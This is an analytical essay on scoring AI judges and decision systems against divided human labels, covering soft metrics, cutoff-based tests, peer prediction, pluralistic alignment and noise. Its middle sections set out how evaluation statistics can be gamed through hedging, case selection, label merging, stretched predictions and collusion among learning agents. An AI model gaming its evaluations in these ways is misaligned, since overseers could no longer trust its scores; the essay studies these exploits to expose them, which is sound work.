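Squared error can lead to the same kind of mistake. If 30% of people call a comment toxic, a judge that predicts 55% scores better than one that predicts 0%, because 55 is closer to 30. But only the judge that predicts 0% allows the comment, as most people would.

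In the later experiments, too, KL from judge to people selected good judges fairly reliably, while KL from people to judge did poorly. KL from people to judge, which corresponds to the logarithmic score, is still a sensible choice when someone will use the probabilities themselves. It does poorly here because the platform keeps only which side of the cutoff each probability falls on.

### Soft scores measure different things

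Other research confirms that replacing majority labels with "a soft score" isn't enough. A comparison by Rizzi and colleagues (2024) found that different soft metrics capture different properties of people's answers. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) cite it in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, their study of detecting arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated (enthymemes). Five people had judged whether each of 1,482 tweets about vaccination or immigration contained one.

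Every model Pastor and Oostdijk fine-tuned stalled at an F1 score of about 0.67 against the majority labels, whether they added data, extra features or a different type of label. (F1 combines the share of real enthymemes a model finds with the share of its detections that are right.) But the models still differed in how well they predicted the annotators' votes. Pastor and Oostdijk group their metrics by what each one measures about the votes, and add one for whether a model's errors fall on votes that were unusual for the annotator who cast them.

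One of their models, betabin, predicts a distribution over the number of votes instead of a single share. It can therefore distinguish readers who are evenly divided from readers who may well agree, but in a direction the model can't predict. A single-share prediction would be 50% in both cases. If each of five readers independently has a 50% chance of seeing an enthymeme, the probability of a unanimous vote is only 6%. If the model instead assigns equal probability to every share from 0% to 100%, that probability is 33%. A score based only on the average prediction can't distinguish the two cases. Betabin matched the ordinary text model on F1 and did better on every measure of the shape of the vote.

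Rankings can change a lot when evaluators move from majority labels to distributions. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes EXIST, a 2023 competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people. The team that ranked highest against the majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organizers scored probabilities against the distribution of labels. Some teams may have put less work into their probabilities, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the top team's system was worse at interpreting the tweets.

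Bazaid and Zubiaga's study covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, with three native speakers of the dialect judging each comment. Training models on the share of annotators who chose each label brought them closer to the annotators on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones. A single average over all comments would therefore depend on how many contested ones the test included. The training also did not reliably teach the models which comments were contested.

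On the same data, GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar F1 scores against the majority labels, but they made different mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A moderator would care about that difference, but neither an F1 score nor an average distance from people's votes shows it.

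### Starting from the decision

Since no statistic selects the best system for every purpose, an evaluator should first ask what will happen with the system's output.

If a platform will block comments above a cutoff, the evaluator can apply the cutoff to both the share of people who find each comment toxic and the system's estimate of that share, then count how often the decisions match. The distance between the estimate and the actual share is a poor substitute for this count. If the cutoff is 50% and 55% of people find a comment toxic, an estimate of 45% is off by 10 points and an estimate of 95% is off by 40, but only the second leads to the right decision. As the Civil Comments figures suggest, the evaluator should also check how well a filter that always gives the same answer would score.

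Errors on individual cases matter less when the goal is to estimate how common something is, because wrongly blocked comments can cancel out wrongly allowed ones. But the evaluator needs to define the quantity being estimated. At the original desk, the average physician would admit 25% of patients, but 30% of patients are ones that most physicians would admit. The human-like sampler and the rate matcher give the first percentage correctly, and the majority follower gives the second.

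A developer who uses a judge to rank several chatbots needs the judge's errors to affect them all equally. A judge that scores every chatbot ten points too low still puts them in the right order, although its scores are poor estimates of how good each one is. Thakur and colleagues found that a crude text-matching program could rank models almost exactly as people did. The direct test is to have people rate answers from several chatbots and compare their ranking with the judge's, because agreement on individual answers can fail to show that a judge favours one chatbot.

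All three tests require human data that match the decision. If the cutoff concerns what people would accept, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters for response sets, at least for a small sample. In their experiments, 200 ratings with both a forced choice and a response set from the same rater were enough to convert the remaining forced choices reasonably well. An evaluator who can't collect these can try a range of values for β and see whether the selected judge changes. In the toxicity study, the best judge changed between β = 0.2 and β = 0.3, so choosing a judge there required knowing roughly how many people in the merged category would also have accepted "toxic". If neither approach is feasible, the software's documentation recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence on forced choices, which at least doesn't depend on a choice of direction.

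## Which statistic can be gamed most easily?

A statistic can suit a decision well and still be a poor target. Once a score determines which system a hospital buys or a company releases, developers will look for ways to raise it, and some scores rise far more easily than the decisions improve. Three tests show how exposed a statistic is:

1. How high can a policy score if it ignores the case?
2. What must an exploiter know about people's choices?
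3. What do users lose when a system reaches the best possible score?

At the original emergency desk, 10% of people would admit each of 70 patients and 60% would admit each of the other 30. The table shows the best score a policy can get without using any information about the patient, and what other information it needs to get that score.

| Statistic | Best score without looking | Best possible score | Knowledge needed |
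|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 match | 100% | 100% | None |
| Match between overall admission rates | Exact | Exact | The overall admission rate |
| Agreement with a random person | 75% | 81% | The more common answer |
| Majority accuracy | 70% | 100% | The more common majority label |
| Total variation (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0 | The most typical share, 10% |
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 0.105 | 0 | The overall admission rate |
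| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.525 | No such knowledge helps |

### Exploits of the formula

A policy that lists both options every time gets a perfect top-2 match score, and one that admits patients at random at the overall human rate gets a perfect score when only overall rates are compared. Both policies are useless for deciding whether to admit any one patient.

Always giving the more common answer gets a system within six points of the maximum agreement with a random person. To gain the last six points, the system has to predict what most people would do in each case. It seems harsh to call that gaming, since the developer has to build a system that can tell the patients apart. But the hospital still loses the minority's view, and its expected admissions rise from 25 to 30.

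A developer can raise kappa by overcalling the rarer answer. In one variant of the desk, admitting ten patients against the majority's view raised kappa from 0.515 to 0.545. But this requires a good estimate of how many people would admit each patient, and a developer with that estimate can already score 0.515 by following the majority.

The distributional scores are easier to game than they look. A policy that reports a 10% chance of admission for everyone has a total variation of 0.15, which is better than the majority follower's 0.19, even though it implies only ten admissions in 100. Squared distance removes the incentive for this particular trick, because the best report that ignores individual cases is then the true overall rate of 25%.

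Hedging works even better. Suppose a developer can tell which patients people disagree about, but not which way most people lean. Reporting 10% for the 70 easy patients and 50% for the other 30 gives a total variation of 0.03, which is close to perfect. Those probabilities are near the human shares, so a hospital could use them to flag contested cases for a second opinion, but they wouldn't help it decide whether to admit any of the 30. A system with a perfect score reports the true shares for every patient, which gives users all the information in people's choices, along with the mistakes people have in common.

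### Exploits of the evaluation

It's often cheaper to leave the system alone and change the test. A better formula gives little protection against this.

The choice of cases can decide which system scores better. On the 70 easy patients alone, the majority follower's total variation is 0.10, while that of a system that always reports 50% is 0.40. On the 30 contested patients, the majority follower's is 0.40 and the other system's is 0.10. An evaluator can therefore favour firm answers by dropping the contested cases, or hedging by dropping the easy ones. Letting a system abstain can have the same effect without anyone openly removing a case.

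Merging labels is another option. Suppose a system and a person each rate the urgency of 100 patients:

| | Person: low | Person: medium | Person: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: low | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| System: medium | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| System: high | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The system and the human labels agree on 60% of patients, and kappa is 0.39. If the evaluator merges "low" and "medium" into "not urgent", agreement rises to 80% and kappa to 0.52. Merging cannot lower raw agreement. Kappa can rise or fall, so an evaluator who tries several groupings will probably find one that raises it. There may be a good reason to merge, such as the hospital treating both groups identically, but the evaluator could have stated that reason before seeing the results.

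An agreement score also depends on who is on the reference panel. Based on the admission rates that Coussens and Ly found, a policy of sending every patient with chest pain home would agree about 67% of the time with a physician at the 10th percentile for admissions, but only about 43% of the time with one at the 90th. Choosing a panel isn't always gaming. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,284 people in which one group earned more for predicting the forecasts of a separate team with a strong record. That group's own forecasts were more accurate than those of people without that incentive. The experimenters chose the team for its skill, whereas a developer might choose a panel because it resembles the system.

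Finally, an evaluator can calculate many statistics and publish only the most flattering one. Each of the four policies at the desk has a perfect score on some measure, even the constant policy, which matches every human decision to send a patient home. An evaluator who commits to the cases, labels, panel and statistic in advance, and keeps to that commitment, cannot use any of these exploits.

### Paying people to match one another

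Economists and computer scientists have studied similar exploits in the field of peer prediction. Researchers in this field look for ways to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check, using only what other people report. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people whenever their answers match. It became known through a computer game in which two players label the same image. The game rewards players for guessing the majority opinion. Lehmann points out that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

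Honesty is the best strategy in this scheme only if others are more likely to have arrived at a person's answer than at any other, whatever that answer is (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*). Someone who knows they hold a minority view will score better by hiding it. If the players can coordinate, they can all get the maximum score by giving the same agreed answer to every question.

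Graders may all end up giving the same report without agreeing to do so. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models graders who form a detailed impression of each essay but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose the teacher sets the bar slightly above average, at 0.1 on a scale where the average essay is 0. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but believes there is only a 48% chance that a colleague's impression also clears the bar, so "low" has the higher expected reward. If graders near the bar all report "low", the effective bar rises, and the same reasoning applies to essays just above the new bar, until everyone reports "low" for every essay.

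Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a remedy for questions with two answers, and Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended it to more. The scheme rewards a match on the same case and deducts a match between answers to different cases:

expected payment = chance of matching on the same case − chance of matching on two different cases

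For physicians at the emergency desk, this gives:

| Reports | Match on the same patient | Match on different patients | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report their own honest view | 73% | 62.5% | 0.105 |
| Both always answer "send home" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one always "send home" | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| One honest, one answering at random | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |

The random answers follow the overall human rates, but any other rates would also earn zero. If someone's answers don't depend on the patient, they match another physician's answers equally often whether the two are judging the same patient or different ones, so the payment cancels out. Honest reports earn something because two physicians agree more often when they judge the same patient.

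The guarantee holds if the cases look alike in advance, so that no rater can tell which will bring the reward and which the deduction, and if each rater uses the same strategy throughout. Raters must also care only about their average payment. Zhang and colleagues show that honesty may no longer be the best-paid strategy if, for example, the employer converts the scores into a bonus for everyone above a cutoff.

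Another assumption is that raters have no information except their own opinion. If both physicians can tell what most colleagues would do and report that instead, they match on every patient and on 58% of pairs of different patients. Each then earns 0.42, four times the payment for honesty. The shared cue can also be unrelated to quality. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who base their reports on an essay's first word. If the agreed rule splits the essays in half, the graders earn 0.5 without reading the rest.

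With more than two possible answers, the simple version also rewards people for merging grades. If one person would give an essay 1 out of 5, a colleague is more likely than usual to give it a 2. If both report 1 whenever they think 1 or 2, they gain more from extra matches on the same essay than they lose from extra matches on different ones. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. The condition that rules out this exploit held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more. Their own scheme, correlated agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same case more often than chance would predict. Merging such answers then brings no advantage, but the designer has to know which answers pair up this way, or estimate it from many reports.

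There is less evidence from real people than there is theory. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more honest, mainly because participants struggle to understand them. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) describe an experiment on an earlier kind of peer prediction. Online workers were honest more often when paid a flat fee than when paid under the scheme. The workers knew the payoffs, but nobody had told them that honesty was a stable strategy.

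### When only the system adapts

A benchmark differs from these games because the human answers are already recorded. The system can't change the physicians' answers, so sending every patient home earns 75% under output agreement instead of 100%. Coordination becomes possible again if the labels can change depending on the system's answers, as when the tumour board in Bangalore reconsidered only the cases where it disagreed with Watson.

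The protection against uninformative answers still applies in full. The expected payment is A − E, the numerator of kappa, which is zero for any policy that ignores the case, no matter who is adapting.

The guarantee of honesty doesn't carry over from physicians to systems. Each physician had one opinion to report, but a system may have learned how opinions divide, and it's unclear which single answer would then be honest. Against a fixed panel of physicians, the human-like sampler scores 0.105 and the majority follower scores 0.21. The scheme also rewards overcalling as strongly as balanced accuracy does, since the system gains by admitting whenever the share of people who would admit a patient exceeds their overall admission rate. Frongillo and colleagues find something similar for human raters with detailed impressions. In many cases, the scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh works with only one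 threshold between "high" and "low", which is set by the pattern of opinions rather than by the designer.

A system can still game agreement scores by exploiting cues, but only cues that people already follow. If human graders tend to favour long essays, a program can match many of their grades by counting words.

The theory is less reassuring when people and systems both adapt. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) prove in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* that, under correlated agreement, two learners who base their reports on their accumulated rewards can settle on honest reports or on exactly reversed ones, which the scheme can't distinguish from honest ones. But this holds only for certain ways of learning, and they also show that some learners can still collude on answers that ignore the case, even if they do as well over time as the best fixed strategy would have done.

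### Weighted kappa and essay scoring

Automated essay scoring has a long record of developers competing on an agreement statistic. The usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. A program that is off by three points on an essay pays nine times the penalty for being off by one. For scores i and j on a scale with N levels, the penalty is

w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

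and the statistic is

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty on the same essay) / (average penalty if scores were paired at random)

With only two levels, this is ordinary Cohen's kappa. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, uses this formula in the contest rules that *DSBench* (2024) reproduces, and *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) still describes it as the field's standard.

Weighted kappa is hard to game by ignoring the individual case. According to *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), giving every essay the most frequent score can yield an accuracy of 60% or more but a kappa of zero.

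It does less well at the optimum. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, work out which predictions maximize it for a simple linear model. They start from the predictions with the smallest squared error and find that a developer should stretch them away from the average, dividing each one's distance from it by the best attainable kappa. Suppose a program's predictions correlate at 0.7 with the human scores:

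| | Spread, relative to human scores | Squared error, relative to human variance | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-error predictions | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The same predictions, stretched | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The stretched scores have a higher kappa, even though they rank the essays in the same order and have 18% more squared error. A common rule accepts a scoring program only if its weighted kappa with human scores is at least 0.70. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena attribute this rule to Williamson and colleagues in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. In this example, stretching the scores makes them less accurate but allows the program to pass. Still, a school may prefer scores that are spread out as widely as a teacher's, because the predictions with the smallest error bunch around the average and would rarely give excellent essays top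 marks.

Contest entrants who must submit whole-number scores can get much the same effect by moving the cut-offs for rounding their predictions. Vaughn and Justice list three Kaggle contests that used weighted kappa, two on student writing and one on diabetic eye disease. They show why entrants would want to tune their predictions to the metric, but not how many did so or how much they gained.

The evaluator's choices can change the score more than stretching does. Doewes and colleagues used essays from one of those contests, each scored by two people, and trained programs to predict either the mean of the two scores or their sum. On one essay question, a simple regression model had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the mean and 0.74 with the sum, so it was rejected on the mean and accepted on the sum, though both came from the same human scores. The gain probably comes from rounding, because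 a mean of 3.5 has to become a whole number, while a sum of 7 already is one. Doewes and colleagues attribute it to the wider scale, but doubling every score leaves weighted kappa unchanged. Ordinary kappa was lower with the sum, falling from 0.53 to 0.35 for their best model on that question, because exact matches are harder on a finer scale.

A few essays with extreme scores can also raise weighted kappa. In another of their examples, two raters give three essays the scores 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, for a weighted kappa of 0.50. If both had given the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, it would be about 0.79, although they would still disagree about the other two. On a wide scale, weighted kappa can also be high when exact matches are rare. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) lists a weighted kappa of 0.721 for two sets of essays. The scores matched exactly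 for 65% of essays in the set scored from 2 to 12, and for 29% in the set scored from 2 to 24.

None of these figures shows whether a program judges what teachers care about. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) altered up to 25% of a response and found that scoring models still gave high scores with high confidence. It criticizes researchers for continuing to improve weighted kappa without checking coherence, vocabulary or factual accuracy. A program can agree closely with teachers on ordinary essays and still miss damage that any teacher would notice, because ordinary essays seldom contain it.

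Matching the agreement between two people is a low bar here too. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows that this agreement can be lower than the highest weighted kappa a program could reach. In classical test theory, each human score is a true score plus random error. If two equally reliable raters have a weighted kappa of 0.70 with each other, a program that predicted the true scores perfectly would reach about 0.82 with either of them. A program at 0.70 could therefore still raise its kappa a good deal, either by scoring essays better or by gaming the statistic.

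### Does training make models match people less well?

Developers train language models to give good single answers, which might make the models worse at matching the range of human answers. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, risky choices and moral dilemmas. The score, based on total variation, is 100 for an exact match and 0 for doing only as well as giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

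The researchers compared 13 pairs of models, each with a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where most people agreed. The gain shrank as people's answers became more evenly spread, and became a loss on the most divided questions. The correlation between the spread and the gain was −0.942.

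That number is less striking than it looks, partly because it appears to describe averages over groups of questions. Part of the pattern also follows from arithmetic, as it did for the everyday dilemmas. A model that only became more confident would score better on questions where people agree and worse on questions where they are divided, even if it had learned nothing about people.

The researchers estimate that the narrower range of the tuned models' answers lowered their scores by 1.74 points on average, while other effects of tuning, probably including better instruction following, raised them by 6.46, so tuning helped overall. They used token probabilities to score base models and stated percentages to score tuned ones, for which stated percentages gave better results. The loss could therefore be larger if tuned models had to give their own answers instead.

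The scores also depended on which questions were chosen. The best models often did worse than an even guess on datasets about manipulative personality traits, conspiracy beliefs or humour. An even guess is also easy to beat. On SimBench's scale, reporting a 10% chance of admission for every patient at the emergency desk would score 52, well above the majority follower's 39.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with models of the same size trained on human feedback. The models predicted the share of annotators who would call a post hateful, see a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot response over another. Each of the five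 datasets had 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority.

Across 50 matched comparisons, the reasoning models were closer to people only 18% of the time on the contested items, but 62% of the time on the random ones. They were also slightly worse at identifying which random items were contested, winning 40% of comparisons, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped the models trained on human feedback, which won about 70% of comparisons on both kinds of item. Ni and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models' training makes them worse at predicting disagreement, and suggest that it teaches them to predict as if everyone will apply the guidelines in the same way.

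The contested items are a poor test of that, because a model can score well on them by hedging. The human shares all lie between one third and two thirds, so a guess of 50% is never off by more than 17 points. Yet the language models' average error was at least 19 points for every dataset and prompting style. The clearest example of the problem is ModernBERT, a small model trained on annotators' answers. On the chatbot responses, its uncertainty had almost no correlation with people's (0.003), so it didn't identify which items were contested. But it had the lowest average error of any model on the contested items, at 9 points, probably because it had learned to answer close to 50% for nearly everything.

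The study therefore shows that the reasoning models made more confident predictions than people's answers justified, but not that they understood disagreement less well. Four of the five reasoning models had also been trained to imitate R1's output rather than through reinforcement learning. In SimBench, letting models reason for longer made little difference, changing scores by between −1.4 and +1.2 points in four comparisons.

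Whether a model reasons may matter less than what the reward applies to. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares a reward for sampling a matching answer, which favours the most common label, with one based on the Brier score. In an exploratory experiment on ChaosNLI, the choice of reward made no robust difference when it applied only to the model's reasoning, but it mattered when training acted directly on the answer probabilities. Training can also preserve disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts a whole distribution of ratings, and its predictions split into separate peaks more often on items that divided people more.

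Distributional scores are easier to raise than they seem, because much of the mismatch can be removed after training. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied models that rate the severity of cyberbullying. Softening a model's probabilities by temperature scaling closed half the gap to the annotators' distributions, without using those distributions. Temperature scaling never changes the model's top choice, so a platform that acts only on that choice would make the same decisions.

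### How far the statistics can be ranked

The easiest statistics to game are top-k match, when the list length can be chosen freely, and any comparison of overall rates. A system can get a perfect score on either while ignoring the case and using at most one fact about people.

How easily raw agreement and majority accuracy can be gamed depends on the data, since a constant answer scores well on them only when one answer is much more common than the rest. Kappa is harder to game than either when one answer is rare, provided the evaluator calculates it separately for each question. Weighted kappa is also harder to game under those conditions, but stretching the predictions or changing the scale can raise it by four to eight points, enough to turn a fail into a pass.

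Proper scores for individual cases have the best optimum, because only the true human shares maximize them. But they can still be gamed by hedging when most of the test cases are contested, and a developer can improve them a good deal by adjusting confidence alone. Whether they are harder to game than kappa is a matter of judgment, since none of these studies put the same system under the same pressure to raise each statistic in turn.

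An evaluator can at least expose the simplest exploits by publishing the best score a policy could get without using any information about the case. For the contested items in the study by Ni and colleagues, this would have meant adding one row for a constant guess of 50%.

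## Should a decision system reproduce human disagreement?

A proper scoring rule is a good test of how well a system predicts the split in people's decisions, but it doesn't determine whether the system's own decisions should split the same way. At the emergency desk, the human-like sampler admits 60% of the contested patients because 60% of physicians would. Whether that is desirable depends on the system's job, which could be to predict what people would choose, advise someone who will choose, or make the decision itself.

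### Predicting, advising and deciding

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to represent people who disagree. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together (the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). A steerable model faithfully adopts a specified perspective, which is also the aim of decision-maker alignment.

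Sorensen and colleagues recommend the distributional kind for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey. A distributional match is the right target for this use because a simulated population that always gave the majority answer would show no minority. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) scores its simulation by total variation. On held-out survey questions, the simulation's distance from real answers was 0.045, compared with 0.051 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.056 for the national figure, which was already close.

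A system can match the distribution of answers in the whole population and still be wrong about groups within it, as well as about individual cases. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences predicts the overall 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

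A system that advises people can report how their judgments split instead of drawing its advice at random. If the desk's software shows that about six in ten physicians would admit a patient, the physician can weigh that against what else they know. The human-like sampler could give two physicians with identical patients different advice, "admit" to one and "send home" to the other, and neither would learn that their colleagues disagree.

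Reporting a split also requires deciding which options to mention. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a minimum level of support. With a minimum of 15%, the software would mention only "send home" for the 70 easy patients and both options for the other 30. Too low a minimum creates false balance, which the software can reduce by showing each option's level of support. The split also depends on which options people were offered. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-sided dilemmas, and people chose one of the additions about 60% of the time.

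A decision system has to commit to one option for each case. The majority follower always gives identical patients the same decision, but the sampler may not. It would give two identical contested patients different decisions 48% of the time. Averaged over all 100 patients, the figure is 27%, exactly how often two physicians disagree.

Sampling copies people's mistakes as well as their values. If the majority is right about every patient, the sampler errs on 19 of 100 patients and the majority follower on none. The sampler does better only where the majority is usually wrong. Even if majorities are right on only 70% of the contested patients, the majority follower errs on 30% of them and the sampler on 46%. A hospital that suspects most physicians are wrong about some kind of patient would do better to change its rule for those patients than to sample.

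### What disagreement is worth keeping for

The majority follower gives the minority no influence over the 30 contested patients or any similar patients who arrive later. Sorensen and colleagues argue that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise when it is information, and that many societies value competing perspectives for their own sake. Sampling would give each view influence in proportion to its support.

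But influence through sampling does little for the people affected. Suppose 40% of physicians would send a patient home because they give more weight to the comfort of recovering there. A system that samples from physicians' answers would send about 40% of such patients home, regardless of whether they want to go. Asking patients where they would rather recover would serve these physicians' concern for comfort much better.

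A stronger argument for reproducing disagreement concerns scale. Sorensen and colleagues cite research on "algorithmic monocultures", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm and unfairness grows. Suppose 40% of lenders would approve a certain loan applicant. If the applicant tries three lenders who decide independently, the chance of at least one approval is 78%. If all three use a system that follows the majority, the chance is zero. If each system instead approves the applicant at random, independently and with 40% probability, the chance is 78% again, but approval depends on luck. Lenders with different published policies would also give the applicant another chance, and the applicant could find out in advance where to apply.

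Someone whom a system has turned down also has better grounds for an appeal if they know that, say, four in ten people would have decided the other way. An answer alone doesn't show this, whether the system follows the majority or samples from human answers. A system can publish the share of people who chose each answer, refer close cases to a person and still decide the rest by a fixed rule.

These arguments therefore support reporting disagreement more than reproducing it in a system's decisions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and that its randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour "needs to be tightly controlled".

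### The case for consistency

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" to mean variability in judgments that should be identical. An earlier article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, also titled *Noise*, describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

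An organization can measure noise by giving the same case to many employees, even if it doesn't know the right answer. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave its analysts identical information about a company. On average, two analysts' valuations differed by 44%. Kahneman says in the interview that judges should be interchangeable, so that a sentence doesn't depend on who hands it down.

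A hospital can try to make inconsistent physicians more consistent, but adopting a human-like sampler would make their inconsistency official policy. It would also be hard to hold anyone accountable for the results. A physician who sends a patient home can give a reason, and a colleague can dispute it. If the sampler admits one patient and sends an identical one home, the decisions differ only because of a random number.

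Removing the randomness doesn't remove bias. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes research by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm outperformed judges on bail decisions. The judges did especially badly with the highest-risk defendants. If the strictest judges had concentrated on the riskiest defendants, they could have jailed only 48.2% as many people for the same reduction in crime. A sampler trained on the judges' decisions would copy this weakness, and a majority follower might too, because the whole population of judges shared it.

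Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) accepts that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or what they predict, reflect it. Weller and Barkett's *Whose Alignment?* (2026) gives an example from a German dataset of credit ratings, which it treats as a lender's past decisions. It estimates how much each fact about the applicant contributed to the ratings. Sex and marital status together had a weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker had 0.13, not far below length of employment at 0.17. A system that matched those ratings perfectly would reproduce the lender's use of sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. The language models tested in the paper relied on these three attributes less than the lender had.

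Defenders of disagreement can reply that calling it "noise" assumes it is unwanted, which critics need to prove. Sibony defines noise as "unwanted" variability and stresses that word, and The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* says that diversity of opinion is often highly desirable. Sibony's example is diagnosis, where at least one of two doctors who disagree must be wrong. But two physicians deciding whether to admit a patient may agree on the facts and weigh the risks of a hospital stay differently, so neither is necessarily wrong.

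Variation can also help people discover mistakes. Coussens and Ly needed this variation to compare patients whose physicians admitted many people with patients whose physicians admitted few. *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence* (Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues, 2022) debates whether noise can help groups find better solutions. But a hospital that wants to learn which policy is better can run a trial, with patients' consent and a record of each patient's assignment. It would have no reason to assign patients to policies in the same proportions that physicians happen to choose.

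For a single institution that answers for all its decisions, the case for consistency seems stronger. The institution can still use what it knows about disagreement when it chooses its rule, explains a decision or hears an appeal.

### Telling error from principled disagreement

How much respect a split deserves depends partly on whether people hold their views firmly. Asking the same people again gives a rough measure. Suppose person i would answer "admit" for a certain patient with probability p(i) each time. For a question with two answers,

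self-agreement − agreement between two people = 2 × variance of p(i) across people

If everyone wavers to the same degree, one person's two answers match no more often than two people's answers do, and the difference is zero. Dividing the difference by one minus the agreement between two people gives the share of the disagreement that comes from stable differences:

stable share = (self-agreement − agreement between people) / (1 − agreement between people)

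Kappa's formula, with agreement between people in place of chance agreement, estimates how much disagreement comes from stable differences of opinion. For a patient whom 60% of physicians would admit, two physicians agree 52% of the time. If physicians repeat their own answer 80% of the time, the stable share of disagreement is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 58%. The rest comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. If they do, it will overstate the stable share.

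A view can be stable without being principled. A judge who is always too strict with certain defendants will pass a test of stability. Someone who wavers may have noticed that the options are nearly equal. Another check is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the decision changes.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) used this check on disability assessments. The order of the information and the type of photograph had little effect on the decisions of human experts or language models. But in both groups, decisions to grant benefits had no statistically significant relationship with the assessors' own ratings of how well the person functioned. A small study can miss a weak relationship, but this result is worrying for anyone who would use the experts' decisions as a target, because a model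 could agree with them closely and be just as incoherent.

A third check is to give everyone the facts that some of them lacked. Disagreement that remains after all three checks is more likely to reflect values, though a shared misconception could also remain.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

Researchers who simulate particular people also judge accuracy against how consistently those people repeat their own answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey. The predictions matched people's real answers 68.85% of the time. When people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing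 the first figure by the second gives a "normalized accuracy" of 0.85.

The division makes some sense, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes from one week to the next. But 0.85 sounds closer to perfect than it is, as a 2026 revision of the study shows. The revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and includes the accuracy of simply giving the sample's most common answer to every question:

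| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by self-agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

A policy that uses no information about the individual already scores 0.75. The last column sets that policy's score as zero, and on this scale the model with interviews scored halfway between the policy and people's own consistency.

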